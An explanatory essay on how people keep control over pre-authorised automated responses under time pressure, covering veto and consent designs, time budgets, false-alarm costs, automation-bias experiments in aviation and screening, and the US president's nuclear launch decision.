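# Human control over pre-authorised automated responses under time pressure

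## What it means to authorise a response in advance

A pre-authorised response is an action that somebody approves before an event, for a machine or a person to carry out once stated conditions hold. Nuclear forces, air defences, airliners, power grids and computer networks all rely on such responses because some emergencies unfold faster than people can deliberate. People have time to debate the response when they approve it, but may have only seconds or minutes once the event begins. How much the person on duty can still decide during the event varies greatly between arrangements, and in some that person can decide nothing.

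Crash Detection, a feature of recent iPhones and Apple Watches, is an everyday example. According to Apple, when the sensors register what looks like a severe car crash, the device sounds an alarm and shows an alert for 10 seconds. If the owner neither calls for help nor dismisses the alert, the device starts a 30-second countdown with loud sounds and vibration, then calls the emergency services and plays them a recorded message with the location. The feature is on by default, but the owner can switch it off.

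Apple made most of the decision to call long before the crash. It fixed what counts as a crash, how long the device waits and what happens if nobody answers. That makes Apple the *rule author*, the person or body that fixes the conditions and options beforehand. The *operator* is the person on duty when the conditions are met, here a driver with about forty seconds to stop the call. The driver could choose earlier whether to leave the feature on, but could not set the length of the countdown. An earlier version of the same Apple instructions gave it as 20 seconds.

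### Standing rule, veto and consent

Pre-authorised responses take three forms, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when nobody says anything. Under a *standing rule* the machine acts by itself once its conditions hold, and no person decides at that moment. Under a *veto* the machine will act unless a person stops it in time. Under *consent* the machine proposes, and nothing happens until a person approves. (The research literature calls the veto "management by exception" and consent "management by consent".)

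If the operator does not respond, the system therefore acts under a veto but not under a consent requirement. The choice between them determines whether the system will err by acting or by failing to act when the operator is overloaded, absent or unconscious. Crash Detection has to use a veto, since a driver who has passed out cannot consent. That driver cannot veto the response either, so for them the veto is in effect a standing rule.

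Any of the three forms can come with a *menu*, the prepared set of options from which a person or a machine selects. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a car's route planner to show why the menu matters. If the planner offers a single route to accept or reject, the driver can only halt the process. They class this as "trivial monitoring", though they grant that halting can be a crucial safety role. If the planner offers several routes, the driver completes the decision by choosing one. The driver can also be involved throughout, deciding such things as when to travel and how many stops to make. A menu can also be too long to use. A person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but can't choose from a list of the million or so possible combinations of answers. Whoever writes the menu also decides what to leave out, and the operator may never learn what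 was omitted.

An action that a person takes by hand may still have been decided in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide to what reactor crews may do by hand during a fire, separates preventive actions from reactive ones. Crews take preventive actions as soon as they enter the fire procedure, with no further diagnosis, and often the only criterion is that there is a fire. For a reactive action, the operator has to notice a change and work out, with the procedure's help, how to respond. A crew taking preventive actions is carrying out the rule author's decision, much as a relay would. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for people who oversee AI systems, between interventions that policies determine beforehand and those that people deliberate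 just in time.

### Meaningful human control and the causal roles of people

The control at stake here is usually called *meaningful human control*. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons from 2013 onwards, as Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) recount in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*. It argued that letting machines apply force with no human control is ethically and legally problematic, and that some kinds of human control are too superficial to count. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Many states favoured the phrase, partly because it spared them from defining autonomy, and it has since spread to cars, medicine and recommender systems. Abbink and colleagues consider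 what it requires in detail an open question. They also warn against overrating control, since a machine can be faster and more accurate than the person supervising it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask a narrower question, which is what the process would have produced without the person. If the answer is "nothing", the person is a necessary link in the decision, like a gate. If the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result, the person is a corrector, like a switch. They treat the anticipatory role as a special kind of correction, in which a person sets limits or thresholds on what the system may do beforehand and takes no part when it acts. An operator who must consent is therefore a gate, one who can veto is a switch, and a standing rule leaves people only the anticipatory role. An older scale of automation by Parasuraman,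 Sheridan and Wickens puts approval at level 5 and a time-limited veto at level 6, as if they differed only slightly in degree. Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels.

One driver can hold all these roles at once. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. For the anticipatory role, however, they require that somebody be able to look at how the system has behaved and revise the limits, a condition that matters for every standing rule. They class a choice that nobody can revise during the system's life as ordinary design rather than human involvement in its operation.

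The taxonomy describes a person's position, not how well they fill it. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is a gate, even if they click without judging and so oversee nothing. Chiodo and colleagues would classify the same person's role as trivial monitoring, because a yes or no cannot change the machine's output. These views are compatible because the first concerns whether an output takes effect and the second concerns who shaped it. An operator under consent can have full power over whether the machine acts without having any power over what it does.

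### The time budget

How long an operator has to think is a matter of subtraction:

time budget = warning time − detection − briefing − execution

Warning time runs from the first sign of the event to the harm. Detection is the time the sensors need to register and confirm the sign, briefing is the time needed to present the situation to the operator, and execution is the time between the decision and its effect. The warning time left after these three must be long enough for a trained person to judge the case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar scheme for fires. It compares the time available, from the operator's cue to the adverse consequences, with the time needed for diagnosis and implementation. Diagnosis includes making the decision, and implementation includes fetching equipment, travelling to the right place and checking that the action worked.

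In an invented chemical plant, a runaway reaction would burst a tank 180 seconds after the first abnormal rise in temperature. The sensors need 30 seconds to tell a real rise from noise, the briefing on the control-room display takes 25, and the quench valve, which floods the tank and ruins the batch, needs 45 seconds to take effect. That leaves 80 seconds for the crew to decide. In drills, half the crews decide within 50 seconds and the slowest within 70, so the plant can require the crew's consent before the valve opens.

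Then the owners switch to a faster catalyst, and warning time falls to 120 seconds. The other figures stay the same, so the time left for a decision drops to 20 seconds. If no crew can decide that fast, the tank will burst if the system has to wait for consent. A veto would still be of some use to an operator who already knows that a technician is heating the sensor for a test, but nobody would have time to examine the alarm afresh. The owners' purchasing decision has therefore removed the control room's choice.

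A valve that works in 15 seconds instead of 45 would increase the time available for consent to 50 seconds, which is enough for half the crews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an action feasible if people can do it in the time available, even if they succeed in only one attempt out of three. It calls an action reliable only if different crews repeatedly succeed at a high rate under varying conditions. Consent with the new valve would be feasible but unreliable, so the plant should not count on it.

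Nuclear engineers have turned this comparison into a design rule. The American standard on operator response times, as GlobalSpec summarises it, gives criteria for whether an operator may start a safety function or a machine must do it. John McDermid argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that when there is too little time for a person to respond, people can still exercise control by deciding whether to let the system operate at all. His example is the stock exchange, where computers suspend trading in a share once its price leaves a set range. This approach requires stronger evidence that the system works before it goes live, because nobody will be able to step in afterwards.

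### False activations and missed events

Even with time to spare, a human check can do more harm than good. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, F the cost of a *false activation* (a response when the event has not happened) and M the cost of a missed event. Acting on the alarm carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it carries p × M. Acting is therefore right when

p > F / (F + M)

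If missing an event is ten times as bad as a false activation, the threshold for responding is a 1/11 probability, or about 9%, that the event is real. A machine may therefore be responding correctly even if nine in ten of the alarms it responds to are false.

Now put a person between the alarm and the response. The person catches a share r of the false alarms, but also loses a share s of the true ones, by rejecting them wrongly or by running out of time. Compared with acting on every alarm, the check pays only if

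(1 − p) × r × F > p × s × M

Suppose that half the alarms are true (p = 0.5), that F = 1 and M = 10, and that the person catches 60% of the false alarms (r = 0.6). The left side is then 0.3. If the person loses 2% of the true alarms, the right side is 0.1 and the check is worthwhile. If the person loses 10%, the right side is 0.5 and the system would do better without the check, even though the person stops most of the false alarms and passes nine out of ten true ones. The break-even point is a loss of 6%.

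The result depends heavily on p. If only one alarm in ten is true, the check is worthwhile as long as the person loses fewer than 54% of the true ones. If nine in ten are true, the limit is about 0.7%. Time pressure affects s and r, depending on whether the operator must consent or can veto. If time runs out under consent, a true alarm goes unanswered and s rises, whereas under a veto the response to a false alarm goes ahead and r falls.

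*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's archive, gives a general method for choosing between person and machine. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, along with the costs, the benefits and the prior probability of a failure. Those rates are often guesses. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered whether reactors should automate more of their operators' tasks. The estimate in its *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. These were working assumptions in an analysis that the Commission itself called very uncertain, and they are no guide to operators today. The Commission eventually closed the issue without new requirements, citing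 better training and emergency procedures among its reasons; in the terms used here, the plants had worked on s instead of replacing the operator.

F and M are harder to settle than the rates, because the harms fall on different people. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports that in the winter after Apple introduced Crash Detection, the emergency call centre of Pitkin County, Colorado, was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day from the county's four ski areas. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports that a sheriff in Minnesota had counted 155 false calls since 1 December. A false call barely affects the skier or Apple, but it takes up dispatcher time that another caller may need, so a rule author who leaves the dispatcher out will set F too low.

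### Five conditions for a real choice

An operator has a *real choice* only if they have enough time, independent information, competence, authority and at least one usable alternative, which may be doing nothing. Similar lists appear throughout the literature. McDermid names time, knowledge and skills, and Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers can get, notice and interpret the right information, whether they are able to act, and whether intervention is feasible in the situation. These conditions are easy to claim, so each one needs a test that can be run on the actual system.

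A drill on the installed equipment tests whether crews have enough time. The time allowed must exceed what the slowest trained crews need, including on a bad night with two alarms at once. It can't be based on an average, for the reason given in the chemical plant example.

Independent information is evidence that does not pass through the machine behind the proposal. One test is whether the operator can name such a source and reach it within the time budget. A judge using a sentencing tool, for example, can consult case law. McDermid warns that a person without such a source may act like an automaton and click "OK". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, is also harmful in this situation. Even a second screen may not be enough. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for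 so long that they have come to see danger the way the system does, even when they override it.

An operator's competence shows only in practice, so trainers can mix true and false alarms into exercises without notice and record how many of each the operator gets right, which gives r and s directly. They need to repeat these exercises because skills fade when people rarely use them, and operators of a well-automated system have few occasions to use theirs.

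Operators with formal authority to override an automated response may not be free to use it in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish employment offices that used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the power to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. The advisers were not under time pressure, and people seem unlikely to defy their managers more readily when they have thirty seconds to decide. The test is how often operators have overridden the system and what happened to those who turned out to be wrong. If the system is known to raise false alarms but no overrides have been logged, the operators' authority is probably nominal.

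The remaining step is to work out what would happen if the operator picked each available option now, including doing nothing. Switching the machine off is often the only alternative, and it is not always safe. McDermid notes that a driverless car may need tens of seconds to reach the side of the road, and a ship several days to reach port. The operator's choice should also be checked to make sure it takes effect, since Chiodo and colleagues point out that a system can prompt a person for an answer and then not act on it. In the chemical plant, the operator can ruin the batch or risk the tank. Partial cooling that slows the reaction and gives the operator another minute would be better than either, but it is available only if somebody installed it before the alarm.

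## Experiments on approving and stopping a machine's proposals

Consent, which looks like the safest of the three forms, guards against a bad proposal only if the operator recognises it as bad, and people recognise fewer bad proposals when they are short of time. Some of the most useful evidence comes from aviation studies in which pilots approved instructions they should have refused and air traffic controllers struggled to decide when to step in.

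### Consent in the cockpit

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions on where and how to fly. Each scenario contained a different conflict that the pilots should have caught before letting the automated systems proceed. The researchers varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display design.

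Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, had already described the types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automated system does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in another unexpected way.

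The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop actions they should have disallowed. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight management computers delete every altitude restriction stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply. Pilots often miss the deletion, and the aircraft then fails to meet an altitude the controller assigned.

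According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely given up scanning all their instruments and instead check particular ones for the changes they expect. This should work reasonably well for noticing when the system fails to make an expected change, but an extra change shows up where the pilot has no reason to look. The pilot in the runway example consented only to the new runway, but the same approval also produced the deletion.

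Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the systems, combined with pilots' difficulty predicting what the systems would do next. Displaying the missing information may not be enough. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A better display would presumably highlight what an approval is about to change, including changes the pilot did not ask for.

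Automation that saves the pilot work can also remove a check. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of clearances sent as digital messages, in which time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to detect problems in how the automation carried them out. Loading clearances automatically into the flight computers shortens execution and so leaves more time for judgement, but in this study it also left pilots knowing less about the current state of their aircraft. They were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

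### The double bind of the veto

A veto spares the operator from approving every routine action, which is why planners in the 1990s wanted something like it for air traffic control. Under proposals known as "free flight", pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional situations. This is looser than the countdown on a phone that has detected a crash, because controllers see no deadline for intervening and supervise pilots as well as machines.

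In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods put experienced people into this role. They gathered an airline pilot, a flight dispatcher and four working controllers with nearly 14 years' experience on average around a picture of a future radar screen. All six had studied mock handbooks containing the future rules. In the incident the paper describes in most detail, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft loses its radio just after reporting that it is starting to climb. Its altitude reporting and collision avoidance equipment may have failed too. Nobody knows how high it is, or whether it will fly on to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

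One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would cause a scramble and use far more airspace than necessary. The group then considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre beforehand, but this would overload a busy controller with messages. Taking command of only the leading aircraft would leave the ones behind them to move unpredictably. A general warning would help little, because nobody could predict what the silent aircraft was going to do. Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" The group never agreed, and left the problem to the pilots.

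Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. Early in the incident, a controller does not know which aircraft it will affect, so any useful intervention has to restrict many of them. That is hard to justify on thin evidence, since it reduces the capacity of the airspace, annoys pilots who see no reason for it and may overload the controller. The controller therefore has good reason to wait, but the situation may get worse as the evidence accumulates. By the time the need to act is clear, there may be time to instruct only a few aircraft. Those instructions have to be detailed, and the aircraft that receive them will be flying among others that still choose their own paths, a mixture the controllers generally thought undesirable.

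Here the controller's delay changes what has to be done and therefore how long it takes, which complicates the time budget because the budget treats execution time as fixed. An operator with two minutes left may no longer be able to complete an intervention that earlier would have fit within two minutes.

Dekker and Woods argue that an automatic alarm does not solve the problem because somebody has to decide when it will sound. A low threshold flags conflicts that a controller with more context would know to ignore, while a high one means the controller takes over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. They also doubt that experience would help much. After a close call, controllers tend to intervene earlier, but then they cannot tell whether the intervention was needed. Without evidence that their caution was justified, they may drift back towards waiting longer, until the next close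 call.

They would prefer a machine that keeps the supervisor informed of how much effort it needs to stay on target. In one case from Olson's review where this would have mattered, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine off San Francisco, and the autopilot applied more and more control force to keep the wings level. The crew could not easily see how much force it was applying. When they disconnected it, the force they needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

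Dekker and Woods' evidence comes from six people discussing still pictures, so it does not show how often controllers would fail. Six people may also have more trouble agreeing than one controller on duty would have deciding. But the researchers set no hard time limit and the group still got stuck, so a veto can be difficult to use even when there is plenty of time to think.

### Accuracy under a deadline

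Experiments with deadlines can measure how time pressure affects people who must accept or reject advice. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to look for threats in each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid and some had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image in the first experiment and afterwards in the second.

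When the advice came before people's own inspection, time pressure worsened their performance whether or not they had an aid, but when it came afterwards, time pressure hurt only the people working alone. This supports asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the machine's, although some systems do not allow time for this. Even so, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

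In a separate experiment, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to check each image. For half of the trials they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. They made errors on 16.3% of images with 5 seconds and 9.6% with 10. The shorter limit increased missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. In the calculation above, this means that time pressure mainly raised s, the share of true threats that the human check loses.

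The aid did not help these participants, who were right on 88.3% of images without it and 86.3% with it. This is not very surprising, because the aid itself was less accurate than an unaided person, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 images. People with the aid also searched less of the image before deciding that a bag was harmless.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) tested whether people under time pressure use automated advice better when the aid reveals more about the basis for it. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The more transparent aid improved accuracy overall but did not remove the harm done by the shorter deadline, and explanations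 themselves take time to read. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually improves people's decisions about advice, but that in some studies it made them too inclined to agree.

A larger recent experiment shows how much a human check can worsen results. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people on whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and then gave a final answer with no time limit. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

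The system's answers raised the participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Their final accuracy was 77.6% in the 2-second condition and 79.8% in the 10-second condition, so the aid made up for most of the lost viewing time. But they would have scored 92.3% if they had accepted every answer. They must have been wrong on at least 14% of the cases that the system got right, and on more if they corrected any of its mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, having people check the answers was worse than accepting them all. Passport officers might still want a human check if admitting an impostor does far more harm than delaying a genuine traveller, but they would need to know which kind of error it prevents.

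### Haste and reliance on the machine

Automation bias appears even in experiments that do not focus on time pressure. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, compared people who had an aid for spotting conflicts between aircraft with people doing the same task manually. A correct aid made people more accurate, and an incorrect one led to more errors than having no aid. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, where an aid recommended a left or right manoeuvre, participants followed it on 75.3% of the trials when it was correct and on 56.6% when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

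Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish several ways automation bias can occur. People may not check all the evidence that would contradict the aid. They may also check it but discount it, or look so inattentively that they do not take it in. A second source of information therefore cannot eliminate automation bias by itself.

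It is less clear whether time pressure makes the bias worse. Rieger and colleagues cite several earlier experiments by Rice and others in which extreme time pressure made people rely more on an aid, but their own luggage experiment found no such effect. They suggest that the earlier studies set much tighter limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. They also suggest that their own participants had little reason to trust an aid that was less accurate than they were. If so, the results are compatible, and how much people defer depends on how much the deadline worsens their own judgement relative to the machine's.

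The disagreement is also partly about what counts as reliance. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after viewing for 2 seconds and on 14.8% after 10 seconds, and concluded that time pressure increased reliance. However, the researchers also point out that rushed participants made more mistakes in their first answers, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. These participants had more occasions to change their answers, and may not have become more deferential.

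How often people accept wrong advice is the better measure for designing a human check. When the face recognition system was wrong, its answer reduced people's accuracy, relative to their first answers, by 31% in the 10-second condition, 45% in the 5-second condition and 44% in the 2-second condition. The larger reductions at the two shorter limits were not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition, so I would not read this as evidence that haste is harmless.

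The same data suggest that whether participants switched to the system's answer depended on their own confidence, and little on whether that answer was right. When they had been guessing, they switched on 30% of trials if the system was right and 33% if it was wrong. When they had been definite, they switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases. They could hardly have judged the advice better, because the photographs were no longer visible and they had nothing to check it against.

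Military participants show a different effect, a weaker sense of responsibility when AI advises them. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average sense of responsibility for the decision was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. It was also slightly lower with 4 seconds to decide (70.8) than with 15 (73.3). The researchers interpret this as support for the view that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But the only differences they report in how often people attacked were between types of scenario, so the study does not show that participants deferred to the machine.

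### From the laboratory to the control room

These experiments are strong because the researchers chose the deadline. Rieger and colleagues randomly assigned people a limit of 5 or 10 seconds, and Hua and colleagues tested every participant at all three viewing times with face pairs of equal difficulty. The differences in accuracy can therefore be attributed to the time limit. Accident investigators can rarely separate the effects of haste from those of fatigue, poor training or a confusing display.

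Rare failures are much harder to study. The face recognition system made six mistakes in 78 trials, which was still too few to settle the question of haste. At the failure rate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed for automatic reactor controls, a laboratory running 78 trials per session would see an average of one failure in about 128 sessions. Researchers therefore have to make their machines fail far more often than good machines do in real use, and participants soon learn to expect failures.

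The stakes in experiments also differ from those in real operations. Participants in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* chose unmanned vehicles for missions, with more money at stake in some decisions than in others. On the high-risk decisions they were more likely to verify the advice, even though this cost them money, and more likely to reject it when it was wrong. Laboratory results may therefore make people look more careless than they would be when lives depend on them. Even in danger, though, people can fail to catch an error in time. Olson describes how the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995 accepted an unexpected straight-in approach that left them short of time, and then entered the wrong navigation beacon. They took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft had turned nearly 180 degrees off course, and it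 hit a mountain.

Years of routine probably have the opposite effect to high stakes. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than good experience with it does. A volunteer in an experiment may see several failures in an hour and become warier. An operator whose system has worked for ten years has had no such reminder, and Olson notes that pilots often cannot recall what they learned in training about actions they seldom perform.

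## The US president's menu of nuclear strike options

No US president has had to respond to a nuclear missile attack, whereas most pilots have flown for years and can rehearse the actions they seldom perform. A president facing such an attack might have less than ten minutes to choose a response. Advisers can offer their views, but the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short guide for members of Congress.

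This report calls the arrangement "consent with a menu". Military planners write the strike options beforehand, and no missile launches until the president picks one. A president who says nothing has in effect decided not to launch, but may not see silence as a choice in the middle of an alarm. Researchers have run several experiments on this question.

### From detection to launch order

The procedure starts when satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missiles once they rise above the horizon. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, compare the satellite and radar data and judge how likely the attack is to be real.

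If a warning of an attack seems credible, the Pentagon's command centre sets up a secure conference call between the president, senior commanders and whichever advisers it can reach. An officer describes the attack and the possible responses. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the prepared options in a briefcase, the "football". To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit", which confirms the president's identity but not whether the order is wise. The command centre then sends a coded message to the launch crews, who check that it is genuine and fire the missiles. A 2025 Congressional Research Service primer cites an estimate that about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support this process.

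A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. The 2020 edition of the Congressional Research Service's guide noted that the government would have to complete every step from identifying the attack to firing within that time to launch before impact. Analysts estimate that the president would get less than 10 minutes of it.

The estimate of 10 minutes includes the time the president needs to absorb the briefing. Suppose, using invented figures that fit the estimate, that detection and assessment take 7 minutes, connecting the call takes 4, and authentication, transmission and launch take 10. The president then has 9 minutes. If the briefing takes 4, 5 minutes remain for judgement, including any questions to advisers and their answers.

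Missiles from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in half the time, or 15 minutes. The steps in the example take 21 minutes, so even a president who decided instantly would be too late. Officers could give the president time to decide only by rushing the earlier steps, including the assessment that catches false alarms. General Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and unsuited to debating the decision.

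### Why the president faces a deadline

The deadline exists because the United States wants to be able to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. These missiles sit in fixed silos, and Russia knows where they are. This option is called "Launch Under Attack", and according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, it leaves the president only a few minutes to decide. A president who waited half an hour would probably lose the silo missiles, but could still retaliate hours or days later with missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find at sea.

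Launching early would not stop the warheads already in flight. In the threshold introduced earlier, F / (F + M), F is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake and M is the harm from missing a real attack. M excludes the damage from the attack itself, which the country suffers either way, and covers only what it loses by retaliating later with fewer weapons. If F is ten times M, the president should launch only if the probability of a real attack is above 10/11, or about 91%.

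Defenders of the option would put M higher. Chambers, Warden and colleagues examined the question in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses after Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time. They describe three situations in which speed could help: restoring deterrence after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, destroying enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them, and using US forces before an attack destroys them or cuts them off from the president. The last is the strongest argument for haste, because surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can send them a valid order. Fear of this situation has also led governments to authorise retaliation before any attack.

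They also argue that the ability to launch promptly makes an attack less likely because it complicates an enemy's plans. This is a reason for the rule author to keep the option, but a much weaker reason for the president to use it once an attack appears to be under way, because by then either deterrence has failed or the alarm is false.

Officials reply to critics that nothing obliges the president to launch on a warning. Successive administrations have said that they keep the ability to launch under attack without relying on it. Chambers and colleagues likewise write that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and instead gather more information or choose another course, though they add that holding back could sometimes leave the country worse off. This is correct about the president's authority, but critics are more concerned with how a president would use it. According to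 the Congressional Research Service, some analysts outside the government question whether the United States should keep the prompt option at all, because time pressure could lead to an accidental launch. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* sets out a more radical programme of ending launch on warning and phasing out US land-based missiles.

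### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Warning systems have reported attacks that did not exist. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

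On 3 June 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers called off the alert. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip in the equipment that passed warning messages between the command posts.

Neither fault led to a request for a decision from President Carter, because the officers could check the faulty screens in time against sensors that did not depend on them. A president on a conference call has no independent source of information. Everything the president hears comes through the warning system and the people who run it, so almost all human checking of the evidence happens before the president joins the call.

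An invented example shows how reliable the check has to be. If the system falsely reports a large attack once in 20 years and a real one comes once in 500, only one warning in 26 is true. Suppose officers catch 99% of the false warnings and pass on all the true ones. A warning that reaches the president is then 80% likely to be true, which is still below the 91% threshold. In a severe crisis, when a real attack might come once in 50 years, the same warning would be almost 98% likely to be true. The president's decision therefore depends heavily on a background risk that nobody can measure. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start and note that its probability has received little scholarly attention.

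### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the peace research institute at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation to see what people would do in the president's position. According to the Program on Science and Global Security's project page, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, they collected data from September to December 2021 and recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

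The simulation opens with an alarm. A military officer leads the participant, who plays the president, to a secure place where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. In *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, D'Agostino (2022) recounts that Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, warns that the land-based missiles will be lost unless the president decides before the clock runs out. It recommends three options, all nuclear attacks. Borger (2021), a journalist who tried the simulation, writes in *'15 minutes to save the world'* that he was given the options on three sheets of paper. The mildest would have killed at least five million people and the most extensive up to 45 million. He had trouble concentrating on the details because people were shouting at him from the screens and through his earpiece.

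None of the three written options was to refrain from launching, although participants could refuse all three. Kütt told Borger that most participants had chosen one of the escalatory options and very few had declined. In a talk, *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (CISAC, 2024), Weiner concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. Exact counts could be compiled from *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a deposit of transcripts that record what participants did in the simulation and what they told the researchers afterwards.

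These results show that people under pressure can accept the nuclear options they are given, but it is hard to tell why these participants did. The time limit, the noise, the warning about losing the missiles, the military's recommendations and the missing option all pushed them towards a strike. A participant may have chosen the smallest attack because there was no time to think of anything else, because an expert seemed to recommend it, or because they thought a president ought to retaliate. Participants also had more time than the analysts estimated for a real attack, though the 15 minutes included the briefing as well as the decision.

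The simulation was also meant to alert people to the dangers of current policy. Global Zero helped pay for it, and Weiner and Kütt showed it to members of Congress. Richard Burt, who negotiated arms reductions with the Soviet Union for the first President Bush, said that people come out of it changed. A designer who wants to warn people has reason to make the scene frightening, but forecasting what presidents would do requires a typical scene, and nobody knows what a typical nuclear attack would be like.

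### Adding an option not to launch

A later survey experiment by Weiner and colleagues tested whether listing an option not to launch changes people's choices. Some participants could choose only between nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people refrained when that option was listed. The additional refusals came from the kind of people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that these people wanted to refrain all along but, in the crisis, lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option they had not been offered.

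This helps explain the simulation, where participants who chose the smallest strike may have been looking for the option closest to restraint. But the inference requires that people who weren't explicitly offered the option not to strike could still have refused. If a questionnaire offers only three strikes, someone who picks the mildest may have noticed that a fourth choice was missing. Some people will also pick any option that a researcher adds. Such careless answers would probably draw people from all the strikes, however, so they don't explain as well why the losses fell on the mildest one.

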